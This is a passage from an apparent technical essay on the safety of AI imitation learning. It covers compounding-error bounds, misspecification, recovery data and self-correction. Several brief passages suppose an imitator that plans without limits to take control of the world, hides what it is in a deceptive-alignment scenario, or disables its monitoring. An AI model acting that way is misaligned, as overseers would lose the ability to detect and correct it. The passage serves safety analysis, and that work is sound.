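Cohen answers that the recordings would rule out the dangerous planner. He considers a Bayesian imitator, for which "this person plans without limits in order to achieve some goal" is one hypothesis among many. Such a planner would try to gain control of the world, or at least do something similarly elaborate. The person in the recordings does nothing of the sort, so the hypothesis loses its weight almost immediately. If it gave each of the person's ordinary actions half the probability that the correct hypothesis gave, 20 actions would reduce its relative weight about a millionfold. A hypothesis that the person plans in a human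 way towards a slightly wrong goal might keep its weight longer, but Cohen does not think it would lead to a catastrophe.

This works only where planning with and without limits would lead to different actions. Someone who spends months at a computer passes up many chances to gain money and influence, and a planner without limits would take some of them. Five minutes of careful steering offers no such chances, so both kinds of planner might drive the same way. The recordings would then leave the relative weights of the two hypotheses unchanged, as they do for hypotheses that differ only about an event that has never happened.

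Krueger called this a very good argument but had not decided how conclusive it was. His doubt concerned neural networks, which do not keep a list of hypotheses and weigh them. He pictures their training as a series of sudden insights, with memorised exceptions in between. A network might discover planning in one such step and learn the limits of human planning only later, so for a time it would plan, but not like a human.

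Cohen and Hutter have since replied more fully. An imitator's explanation has to fit all of its recordings, and they think an explanation in which people act like humans in most situations and optimally in a few would be strangely complicated. Developers also could not accidentally record only optimal actions, since people generally cannot recognise them. Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a messy learning system might settle on a wrong explanation close to the right one. They answer that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced algorithm will probably make any small change that would improve the fit.

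Their reply is about the end of training, whereas Krueger's worry is about what happens during it. But behaviour cloning limits that danger, because the network doesn't act while it is training. A planner without human limits could do harm only if developers stopped training too early and deployed it, or if it deliberately hid what it was, as in the deceptive alignment scenario. Stopping too early is a realistic mistake, since training is expensive and nobody can see directly whether a network has learned every human limit.

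A commenter on *imitation learning considered unsafe* suggests, as a safeguard, having a second network at least as capable as the imitator try to distinguish the imitator's actions from the human's. This network would easily recognise an armed takeover of the laboratory as something the human would not do, but it would need access to the imitator's internal states to catch subtler plans. Krueger replies that he does not expect developers to have such an ideal judge in time, and that he is concerned with the systems they will actually try to build in the coming decades.

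### Tests for a planning stage

Researchers could test whether Krueger's intermediate stage exists by training a network to imitate a program that navigates mazes by looking exactly five moves ahead. They would save a copy of the network at regular intervals during training, then place each copy in new mazes where a large prize lies ten moves away. The original program would ignore the prize, while a planner without the five-move limit would head for it. If copies from the middle of training headed for the prize and later copies did not, Krueger would be right about the order of learning. If the copies went straight from clumsy movement to planning five moves ahead, that would support Cohen.

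The researchers would have to run the experiment both with and without distant prizes in the training mazes, because Cohen's argument requires recordings in which the demonstrator passes up those prizes. They would also have to repeat it with larger networks, since a small one may never learn to plan.

Networks trained to imitate human chess players allow a similar test. Kumar S reports that Otter's prediction loss fell steadily over three million training steps, and that its accuracy on validation games closely followed its accuracy in training. These averages could easily hide a brief period in which the network played too well. A better test would be to have copies saved during training play whole games, and check whether any played more strongly than both the final network and the people it imitated.

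Researchers could also check whether a trained network has failed to learn some human limits. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes another model that imitates human chess players, reports that such models predict bad moves less well than good ones. A network that had learned to play sensibly but had not fully learned how people go wrong would show this pattern. The simpler explanation in *Maia-2* is that people try to avoid mistakes, so the ones they make are more random and harder to predict. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could have the network sample moves from its predicted probabilities and count its blunders. If human mistakes are merely hard to predict, the network should blunder about as often as people of the same strength. If it has failed to learn some of their limits, it should blunder less.

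## How small errors grow over a long run

An imitator that nearly always picks the human's action in a single decision may still spend much of a long run doing things the human would not do. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on the resulting damage that grows with the square of the length of the run, so a run ten times as long can do up to a hundred times as much damage. Later researchers found conditions under which this growth disappears, and others under which it is far worse.

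### One mistake and no way back

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the imitator chooses differently in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator meets. Each action costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. Ross and Bagnell's bound, in the form that Ross and colleagues give, is

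$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the imitator does what the demonstrator would have done, so it meets only states that the demonstrator would have met. Its chance of making the first mistake at a given step is therefore no more than its error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step. Adding these chances over the run shows that the chance of any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, $\epsilon$ no longer bounds the imitator's error rate, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The expected extra cost is thus at most $T\epsilon$ at each step and at most $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps.

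For example, a delivery robot might learn a route through a building and be lost for good as soon as it takes one wrong turn. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, it is still on the route after $t$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\bigr) = T - \frac{(1-\epsilon)\bigl(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\bigr)}{\epsilon}$$

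With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the results are:

| Steps in the run | Lost if each mistake costs one step | Lost if the first mistake is final | $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

The robot agrees with its demonstrator 99.9% of the time on held-out recordings, but it loses more than a third of the steps in a 1,000-step run. Lengthening the run from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the number of lost steps by about 75. The growth slows after that because the robot cannot lose more steps than the run contains, so the last figure in the table is not a useful limit.

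The loss can be large even when a mistake is not permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The formula in that example fits a sequence of two symbols where each mistake makes all later answers wrong until another mistake happens to correct them. With the same error rate of 0.001, the program gets about 284 of 1,000 answers wrong. Many real mistakes do less damage, because a competent person taking over could recover within a few steps.

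The same pattern appears in tasks with no fixed end. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) study tasks where each step counts for slightly less than the one before, by a factor $\gamma$. The effective horizon of such a task is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Their upper bound on behaviour cloning's loss grows with the square of this horizon. The bound grows only linearly for a method in which the imitator practises in the environment while a second network is trained to distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's.

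### When nothing can prevent the growth

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, so it leaves open whether a good learning algorithm would have that error rate on a task where mistakes do so much damage. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that behaviour cloning performs as well as the demonstrator on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example after seeing a single recorded run. The example shows that an imitator with error rate $\epsilon$ can do very badly, but not that training would produce one.

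Rajaraman and colleagues therefore ask how well any algorithm could do with $N$ recorded runs of a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. They find that for every algorithm there is some task on which its expected loss is at least of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic. So in the worst case the error does grow quadratically, and using the recordings more cleverly will not prevent it.

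A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose some state occurs at a particular step with probability $p$. The chance that all $N$ recordings miss it and the imitator then meets it is $p(1-p)^N$, which peaks at about $0.37/N$ when $p$ is about $1/N$. Very rare states seldom matter because the imitator seldom meets them, and common ones are in the recordings. But if many states at every step have a probability near $1/N$, the chance of meeting an unrecorded one somewhere in the run is roughly proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|T/N$. If the imitator can't recover, it may then make errors for up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of errors can grow roughly in proportion to $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$.

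In the tasks that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, an imitator in a state absent from the demonstrations has no information about what the demonstrator would do there or where its own actions would lead. Their lower bound holds even if the imitator can act in the environment for $N$ runs and receive the demonstrator's advice along the way. Methods like DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states that the imitator has reached, therefore cannot beat behaviour cloning on the worst tasks.

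Knowing how the environment responds to each action helps. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies a deterministic demonstrator in every recorded state. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its overall pattern of visits close to the demonstrator's. Its loss grows at most as $T^{3/2}$ for a given number of recordings. A robot with a good simulator could realistically have this knowledge of its environment, but an agent whose actions affect people is much less likely to have it.

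### Learning whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra reached a much more encouraging result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They showed that training on the logarithmic loss limits the difference between whole trajectories, and that under certain conditions the limit does not depend on the horizon.

Their measure of the difference is the squared *Hellinger distance*. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each trajectory under the demonstrator and the imitator, it is

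$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{\tau}\bigl(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\bigr)^2$$

This is 0 if the two always give every trajectory the same probability, and 2 if they never produce the same one. Some textbooks divide the sum by two, which would halve the figures below. With $n$ recorded runs, the bound, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* states it, is

$$D_H^2(P,Q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

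Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the imitator can represent, and $\delta$ is the probability that an unlucky set of recordings makes the bound fail. The horizon does not appear in the bound.

The proof compares the imitator's candidate policies with the demonstrator's true one:

1. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The responses contribute the same factor whichever policy is acting. Adding up the logarithmic loss step by step therefore ranks the policies by how probable they make the complete recorded runs.
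2. Take a wrong policy at squared distance $D^2$ from the truth. The chance that it makes the $n$ recorded runs at least as probable as the true policy does is at most $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-nD^2/2}$.
3. There are at most $|\Pi|$ wrong policies, so the chance that any of those at distance $D^2$ or beyond does as well as the truth is at most $|\Pi|e^{-nD^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $D^2$ gives the bound.

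The proof assumes *realizability*, which means that the true policy is one of the candidates. Training must then pick a policy that fits the data at least as well as the true policy does, and almost certainly no distant policy fits that well.

The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's, because their bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings. A recording of 1,000 decisions offers ten times as many chances to expose a wrong policy as one of 100. If one rule governs all the decisions, the error rate per step falls roughly as $1/T$, which cancels one of the two factors of $T$ in the quadratic bound. The total possible loss still grows with $T$, but the share of the run that the imitator can lose does not.

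The argument fails if the imitator has to learn a separate rule for each step, as it may in the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $T$ steps, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|T}$ deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number is proportional to $T$, so the total loss again grows quadratically. Most neural networks avoid this because they use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does for every token.

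Foster and colleagues also tested their theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on an Atari game. For a given number of recorded runs, the walking imitator did about as well over long horizons as over short ones, and the Atari imitator did better over long ones. The results support the theory for ordinary performance, but not for rare, serious failures.

### An event the demonstrator never causes

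For safety, the most useful consequence concerns things that the demonstrator never does. Let $A$ be a set of trajectories that have probability zero when the demonstrator acts, for instance those in which the agent disables its monitoring. Each trajectory in $A$ contributes $(\sqrt{Q(\tau)}-0)^2 = Q(\tau)$ to the squared Hellinger distance, and no other trajectory contributes less than zero. Therefore

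$$Q(A) \le D_H^2(P,Q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Suppose the logarithm in this formula is one million and the developers have one billion recorded runs. The imitator then does the forbidden thing in at most 0.2% of its runs, no matter how long the runs are.

This limit is much tighter than the one obtained from total variation distance. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.002 guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most about 0.045, which would allow the event in 4.5% of runs. The Hellinger bound is tighter because it uses the fact that the demonstrator never causes the event. The bound barely changes if the demonstrator causes the event very rarely. If the demonstrator causes it with probability $p$, the limit is $(\sqrt{p}+D_H)^2$, which is still about 0.2% when $p$ is one in a billion.

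But a bound of one forbidden run in 500 is a poor guarantee against a catastrophe. A company that runs the imitator a million times a day could have up to 2,000 forbidden runs a day without violating it. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developers would need two million billion recordings. Like the bound from total variation distance, this is an upper limit, so the actual rate could be lower.

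The figure of one million also favors the imitator, because it corresponds to policies that take only about 1.4 million bits to write down, or roughly 90,000 parameters of 16 bits each. For a network with a billion such parameters, the logarithm is about 11 billion, and the same billion recordings give a limit above 1, which rules out nothing. Counting every setting of the parameters separately is crude, because many settings behave almost identically. Statisticians can improve the bound by grouping those settings together, but the effective size of a large trained network is hard to calculate.

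The event $A$ can also be "the agent reaches a state that the demonstrator never reaches". The imitator could reach such a state through its own mistakes or through abilities that no human has. In the example, it reaches any such state in at most 0.2% of runs. This bound is the best theoretical support for the premise that an imitator keeps behaving like the human once deployed, but it only limits how often the imitator reaches unfamiliar states, not what it does in them.

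All of this assumes that the environment is the same in use as in the recordings. The proof relied on the environment's responses being a common factor, which they no longer are if the agent is used in a different environment. If even one run in a hundred starts in a situation missing from the recordings, the limit rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, because the imitator might do anything in those runs.

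The recorded runs must also be as long as the agent's runs in deployment. Horizon-independence means that a thousand recordings of a month's work are at least as useful as a thousand recordings of an hour's work. It does not make an agent trained on hour-long recordings safe to run for a month, because the agent may reach situations during the month that never come up in an hour.

### When the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator

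Realizability is almost certainly false for human demonstrators. What a person does depends on memories, moods and things the sensors did not record, and no network is likely to contain exactly the right rule. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* also mentions more ordinary cases where it fails, such as when an imitator sees only the present state while its demonstrator relies on the whole history, or when developers train a small language model to copy a larger one.

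Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can fail badly even when the set of policies is nearly correct. The paper proves that, even with unlimited data, training can choose a policy whose squared Hellinger distance is about $T$ times that of the best policy available.

For instance, suppose a language model writes documents of 1,000 tokens, and its parameters have only two possible settings. Setting A writes exactly as people do, except in one kind of document that makes up one in 10,000. There, it gives each correct token a thousandth of the probability it should. Setting B writes nonsense 39% of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do.

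Training favors B, although anyone would prefer A. A's extra loss on each of the rare documents is $1{,}000 \times \log 1{,}000$, or about 6,900, which averages to 0.69 over all documents. B gives every human document 61% of the correct probability, so its extra loss is $-\log 0.61$, or about 0.49. If documents were 100 tokens long, A's extra loss would be 0.069 and training would favor A. The longer the documents, the more a rare failure that affects every token adds to the average loss of an otherwise excellent model.

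More recordings do not help, since the averages above already assume an unlimited supply. In the worst case, a model that gives zero probability to something in the data has infinite loss, so training rejects it however good it is elsewhere. Developers can limit this by keeping every probability above some minimum. They can also guard against unlucky samples by training on several separate parts of the data and comparing the results. If they do both, and the demonstrator's probability for an action is never more than $W$ times the model's, the amplification is at most of the order of $T\log W$.

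In principle, a training method can avoid this weakness. The paper adapts a statistical technique, the $\rho$-estimator, which compares policies on whole runs and caps each run's influence. In the example, the rare documents would no longer outweigh all the others, and the error would stay within a constant multiple of the best available policy's error, whatever the horizon. But the method has to compare each candidate with its strongest alternative, which is impractical for a large network. Even for a simple class of models, the paper shows that no efficient algorithm can avoid substantially amplifying error if a standard assumption in cryptography is correct.

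The paper also proves that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including next-token prediction, can suffer amplification proportional to $T$. The proof uses an example in which the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is only $2^{-T}$, so for a run of 100 steps even a hundredfold amplification leaves an error far too small to notice. The failure of the ordinary logarithmic loss matters more in practice, because it doesn't depend on such tiny numbers.

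If the network cannot represent the human policy, the limit for an event that the demonstrator never causes gains a second term, which more recordings do not reduce. If the best available policy has a squared distance of one in a million from the human policy and training amplifies this by 1,000, the limit cannot fall below about one in a thousand. The developers may not even know the squared distance, because they cannot measure the distance to a policy that their network cannot represent.

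### Actions on a continuous scale

Unlike a language model, which chooses from a finite list of tokens, a robot chooses continuous quantities such as angles and forces. If the demonstrator turns the wheel by 3.2 degrees and the imitator turns it by 3.2001, that counts as an error even though the difference is tiny. An imitator of continuous actions will almost never match the demonstrator exactly, so its error rate is 1 and the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is useless. The natural remedy is to measure how far apart the actions are, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that small differences can grow exponentially.

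They consider environments that seem very forgiving. If someone nudges the system and then leaves it alone, the effect of the nudge dies away exponentially fast, and it also dies away when the demonstrator is in control. The demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. Even so, there are tasks of this kind on which every simple imitator does badly in use, with an error of at least the order of

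$$1.05^T \times \text{(the achievable error on the demonstrator's states)}$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. "Simple" here means that the imitator is smooth and looks only at the present state, and that any randomness it adds is the same in every state. The result holds for every way of training such an imitator on recordings alone.

If nothing else intervened, a 1-millimetre deviation that grew by 5% per step would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

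Small errors grow because a correction that works in one environment can do harm in another. Simchowitz and colleagues describe two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own environment steady but would destabilise the other. The imitator cannot tell from the recordings which environment it is in. It could stay steady in both by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating. Any simple policy that copies the demonstrator closely enough must amplify deviations in one of the two environments.

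In an experiment on a purpose-built system of this kind, ordinary behaviour cloning, with a network trained to minimise squared error, drifted further and further from the correct path. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at the start, but these did not accumulate, and both ended up performing better than every trained imitator. Among the trained imitators, a diffusion policy, which generates its actions by a more flexible random process, did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when it chose 4 or 8 actions at a time before observing the state again.

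Some imitators can therefore avoid exponential growth in error, including those that choose actions in blocks and those whose randomness depends on the state. Ordinary behaviour cloning can too if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, because they then show how the demonstrator acts slightly off the usual path. Foster and colleagues' success with Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, is consistent with the result, since a worst case need not resemble a particular simulated robot. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment itself amplifies disturbances, as when a robot balances a pole, then for some tasks no method can avoid exponential growth using recordings alone.

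Exponential drift is mainly a reason to expect clumsiness rather than skilled harm. The misspecification result is more relevant to an imitator that writes text or code, because its actions are discrete.

### Does generated text have to go wrong?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that language models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If the mistakes are independent and there is no way back, the whole text is acceptable with probability

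$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% for 10,000. The same formula applies to the lost delivery robot.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion follows only if $\epsilon$ stays the same as texts get longer and models improve. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, a model trained on longer texts can have a smaller error rate per token. If $\epsilon$ is $0.002/T$, the probability of an acceptable text is about 99.8% at any length. LeCun's case is stronger where realizability fails, because the error may then grow with length even with unlimited data, but this doesn't show that it must grow.

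The formula also does not account for error correction. Suppose a writer goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step and, once wrong, notices and corrects the error with probability 0.05 at each step. Over a long text, the share of steps spent in error levels off at about $0.001/(0.001+0.05)$, or 2%. Programs that run their own code and fix what fails do something similar. How well a pure imitator can do this depends on whether its demonstrators recorded themselves fixing mistakes.

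Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied a similar formula to AI agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted measurements of agents on software and research tasks fairly well, so for any one agent, success does seem to decay with task length roughly as LeCun would expect.

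The rate of decay has changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, which is the half-life in Ord's model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the January figures for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference here. If Ord's model holds, the chance of failure per minute has fallen more than two-hundredfold in about three years.

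This is strong evidence against the claim that text generators must fail at long tasks, but much weaker evidence about imitation. The recent systems are not pure imitators, and reinforcement learning has given them practice in the states their own mistakes produce. Researchers would have to run the same tasks on base models of increasing size to find out how much of the improvement comes from better imitation.

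A 50% success rate is also a low standard. With a half-life of 16 hours, Ord's model predicts 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and 99.9% only up to about a minute and a half. Most of these failures would be harmless, so the figures are not rates of dangerous behaviour.

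## Why demonstrations rarely show recovery from mistakes

Foster and colleagues proved a bound on how often an imitator strays into states that its demonstrator never reaches. What the imitator does in those states depends partly on whether the recordings show anyone recovering from a mistake. Recordings of skilled people seldom show this, because skilled people seldom make mistakes that require recovery.

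Suppose a novice driver drifts to the edge of the lane once in every 500 steering decisions, and an expert once in every 50,000. In 100,000 recorded decisions, the novice returns from the edge about 200 times and the expert about twice. Engineers who train a system to copy the expert get better examples of ordinary driving but only a hundredth as many examples of recovery. If they also discard the runs that went badly, they may lose some of those recoveries too.

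*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people recover from mistakes in DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. In a *recovery*, a person brings the robot back from a failed or unfamiliar state to a familiar earlier one. In a *correction*, the person completes the current part of the task. In a 1% sample of DROID, only 3.68% of the runs contained a recovery and 16.58% contained a correction. A run counts even if its only recovery is brief, so the share of recorded time spent recovering is probably much smaller.

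### How much one mistake can cost

The lack of examples matters more in some tasks than in others. Foster and colleagues use a *recoverability parameter*, $\mu$, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. They define it with rewards. In terms of costs, it is

$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\Bigl(Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))\Bigr)_+$$

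Here $Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of the rest of the run if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and the demonstrator chooses every later action. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero.

For a car drifting in its lane, score each step 1 if the car is away from the middle and 0 otherwise. If a good driver can always undo one wrong turn of the wheel within 20 steps, $\mu$ is at most 20, however long the journey is. But if one wrong turn at the start of a 1,000-step run sends the car off a cliff, and every step after that scores 1, $\mu$ is about 1,000. Because $\mu$ is a maximum, one such cliff makes it this large even if the driver can recover quickly from mistakes everywhere else on the route.

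A small $\mu$ limits the damage an imitator can do, but only if the imitator seldom errs in the states that it reaches itself. To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the imitator acts for the first $k$ steps and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $\mu$ to the expected cost if the two disagree at that step, and nothing if they agree. Adding these changes over the whole run gives

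$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \le \mu \times \text{(expected number of disagreements in the imitator's own states)}$$

With $\mu = 20$, an imitator that disagrees with the demonstrator once in a run adds at most 20 to the cost. But behaviour cloning limits disagreements only in states the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrations never show a return from the edge, the imitator may steer wrongly at every step once it gets there. It could then disagree hundreds of times, and the bound on the added cost would exceed 1,000, the number of steps in the run. Because $\mu$ depends on how well the demonstrator recovers, a forgiving task does not protect an imitator that has not learned to recover.

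The size of $\mu$ also depends on how the engineers assign costs. If a run costs 1 when it contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, $\mu$ cannot exceed 1, but a value of 1 means that a single action can turn a safe run into a catastrophic one. The engineers therefore have to compare $\mu$ with the highest possible cost of a run. When the two are close, recordings of recovery cannot help at the worst points, because nobody can recover from there.

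### Adding noise while a person demonstrates

Where recovery is possible, engineers can get a skilled demonstrator to show it by disturbing the demonstration. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the commands a person sends to a robot. The robot moves slightly off course, and the person has to bring it back. The imitator learns from the person's commands as they were before the noise was added.

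The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make, which the engineers cannot know before they have trained it. DART therefore works in rounds:

1. A person gives some demonstrations, and the engineers train a first policy on them.
2. The engineers compare that policy's commands with the person's commands in the recorded states.
3. They set the pattern of the noise to match the differences, and increase its strength if they expect the robot to make larger errors in use.
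4. The person gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the engineers train again on all the data.

For normally distributed noise, the third step starts from the covariance of the policy's errors:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat{\pi}(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\bigr)\bigl(\hat{\pi}(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\bigr)^{\top}$$

If the policy often moves the arm too far sideways but gets the height right, the noise pushes the arm mainly sideways.

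Laskey and colleagues had four people teach a Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a bottle of mustard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more with each method, so each policy learned from 40. Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% when noise was scaled up threefold and 72% when it was scaled up sixfold. The stronger noise may have been too hard for the people to handle, but with only four of them, the difference is weak evidence.

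In simulations of four walking and running robots, a computer program acted as the demonstrator. Noise of equal strength in every direction, not fitted to the robot's errors, worked poorly and led to unsafe policies. Noise fitted to those errors did about as well as having the demonstrator label states that the learner had reached, and it kept the robot closer to good behaviour during training. On the simulated humanoid, the fitted noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, while the half-trained learners in the labelling method earned over 80% less than the demonstrator.

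Laskey and colleagues' theory gives weaker support than these results. It bounds the difference between the robot's total loss in the demonstrator's noisy runs and in the robot's own runs by $T\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of the robot's trajectories from the noisy demonstrator's. Without noise, the divergence is infinite if the robot ever does something that a perfectly consistent demonstrator would not. Normally distributed noise makes it finite, because every action then has some chance of appearing in a demonstration. But the difference between the losses cannot exceed $T$ anyway, so the bound is useful only when the divergence is below 2. Laskey and colleagues also point out that noise doesn't help if the robot can represent the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data.

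Adding noise while a person demonstrates a task can show recovery from small mistakes close to the demonstrator's path. It would be a bad way to teach a car to drive beside a cliff, since the noise could send the car over. The noise also has to resemble the imitator's errors. An experimenter could add random typing errors while a person writes, but the recordings would mostly show the person fixing typos, not recovering from a language model's more serious mistakes, such as a false step in an argument.

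### Recording the way back

Hu and colleagues record recoveries from the robot's real mistakes. They first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then have a person take over when it is about to fail. The person must return the robot to a familiar state, complete the current sub-task, and then end the run. Ending the run there keeps out of the data any later states that the robot would have reached only with the person's help. Hu and colleagues don't use staged failures, because a person who arranges a failure may not produce the states that a particular policy gets into.

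Returning to a familiar state may undo some progress, so a demonstrator aiming only to finish quickly might never do it. Hu and colleagues argue that returning is usually easier to learn than completing the task. Before a robot tries to put a shirt on a hanger, the shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable positions, but it can hang correctly in only a few. If the robot can get the shirt back to any of the acceptable positions on the table, it can try again.

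The benefit of trying again can be large. Suppose one attempt at a sub-task succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a suitable starting state with probability $r$. If it can keep trying and the attempts are independent, its probability of eventual success is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)r}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, this is about 97.6%. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, hanging a shirt takes five sub-tasks. At these rates the robot would complete all five in about 88% of runs, compared with 33% if it got only one attempt at each.

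Hu and colleagues' robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. A robot in another laboratory had needed about 89 hours, or 5,345 demonstrations, to reach 75.0% on a similar task, but the robots, networks and set-ups differed. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, their method was at least twice as data-efficient as training on ordinary demonstrations, which is a more reliable estimate of the benefit. Since they kept the same training objective, this comparison supports their view that the recordings are a large part of the problem.

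They also found that policies from later training rounds made more recoveries in their successful runs and succeeded more often overall. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the later policies had also received more data of every other kind.

One simulated run shows what can happen when a robot doesn't recover from a mistake. A policy that had learned only from full demonstrations failed at first to insert a part, and its arms kept applying excessive force until the part went in. The run counted as a success, so an engineer looking only at the success rate would not have known that the robot could have damaged something.

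### Errors that breed errors in text

Published writing, like expert driving, rarely shows recovery from mistakes. An author who notices a wrong step in a proof usually deletes it before anyone else reads it. The errors that remain are often ones the author did not notice, so the next paragraph builds on them. A model that has just written a false statement may therefore predict human writing most accurately by continuing as if the statement were true. Forum arguments, edit histories and printed corrections do contain some examples of recovery.

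*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier mistakes. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

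To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the proportion of wrong answers in the history rose.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters became less accurate as errors were added to the history, although they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models treat their own past answers as examples to continue, as they do with worked examples in a prompt. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the first turn, the formula $(1-\epsilon)^T$ is too optimistic for these models because their error rate rises during the run.

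The running-total task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also examined other researchers' descriptions of failed runs in more realistic tests of AI agents. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures in one test, 33% in another and 48% in a third involved agents repeating or building on their own earlier mistakes. These figures are subjective because it is often unclear whether a particular step was wrong.

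### Whether models can learn to correct themselves

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it cannot recognise it, or because it does not use an ability it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one version the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the claim appears at the start of the model's own answer. Tsui then measures how much the chance of a correct final answer falls when the mistake is the model's own:

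$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{model's mistake})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{user's mistake})}$$

The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. If a model with that blind spot corrected 80% of mistakes in a user's message, it would correct only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

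Tsui attributes much of this to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. He counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on", which often introduce a correction. In five ordinary fine-tuning collections, the typical example contained none, and at least 95% contained no more than one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. These counts are only a rough guide, because longer texts have more room for such words and "however" has many other uses.

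Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the models' blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% on average without training, so the models already had much of the ability they needed to correct these mistakes.

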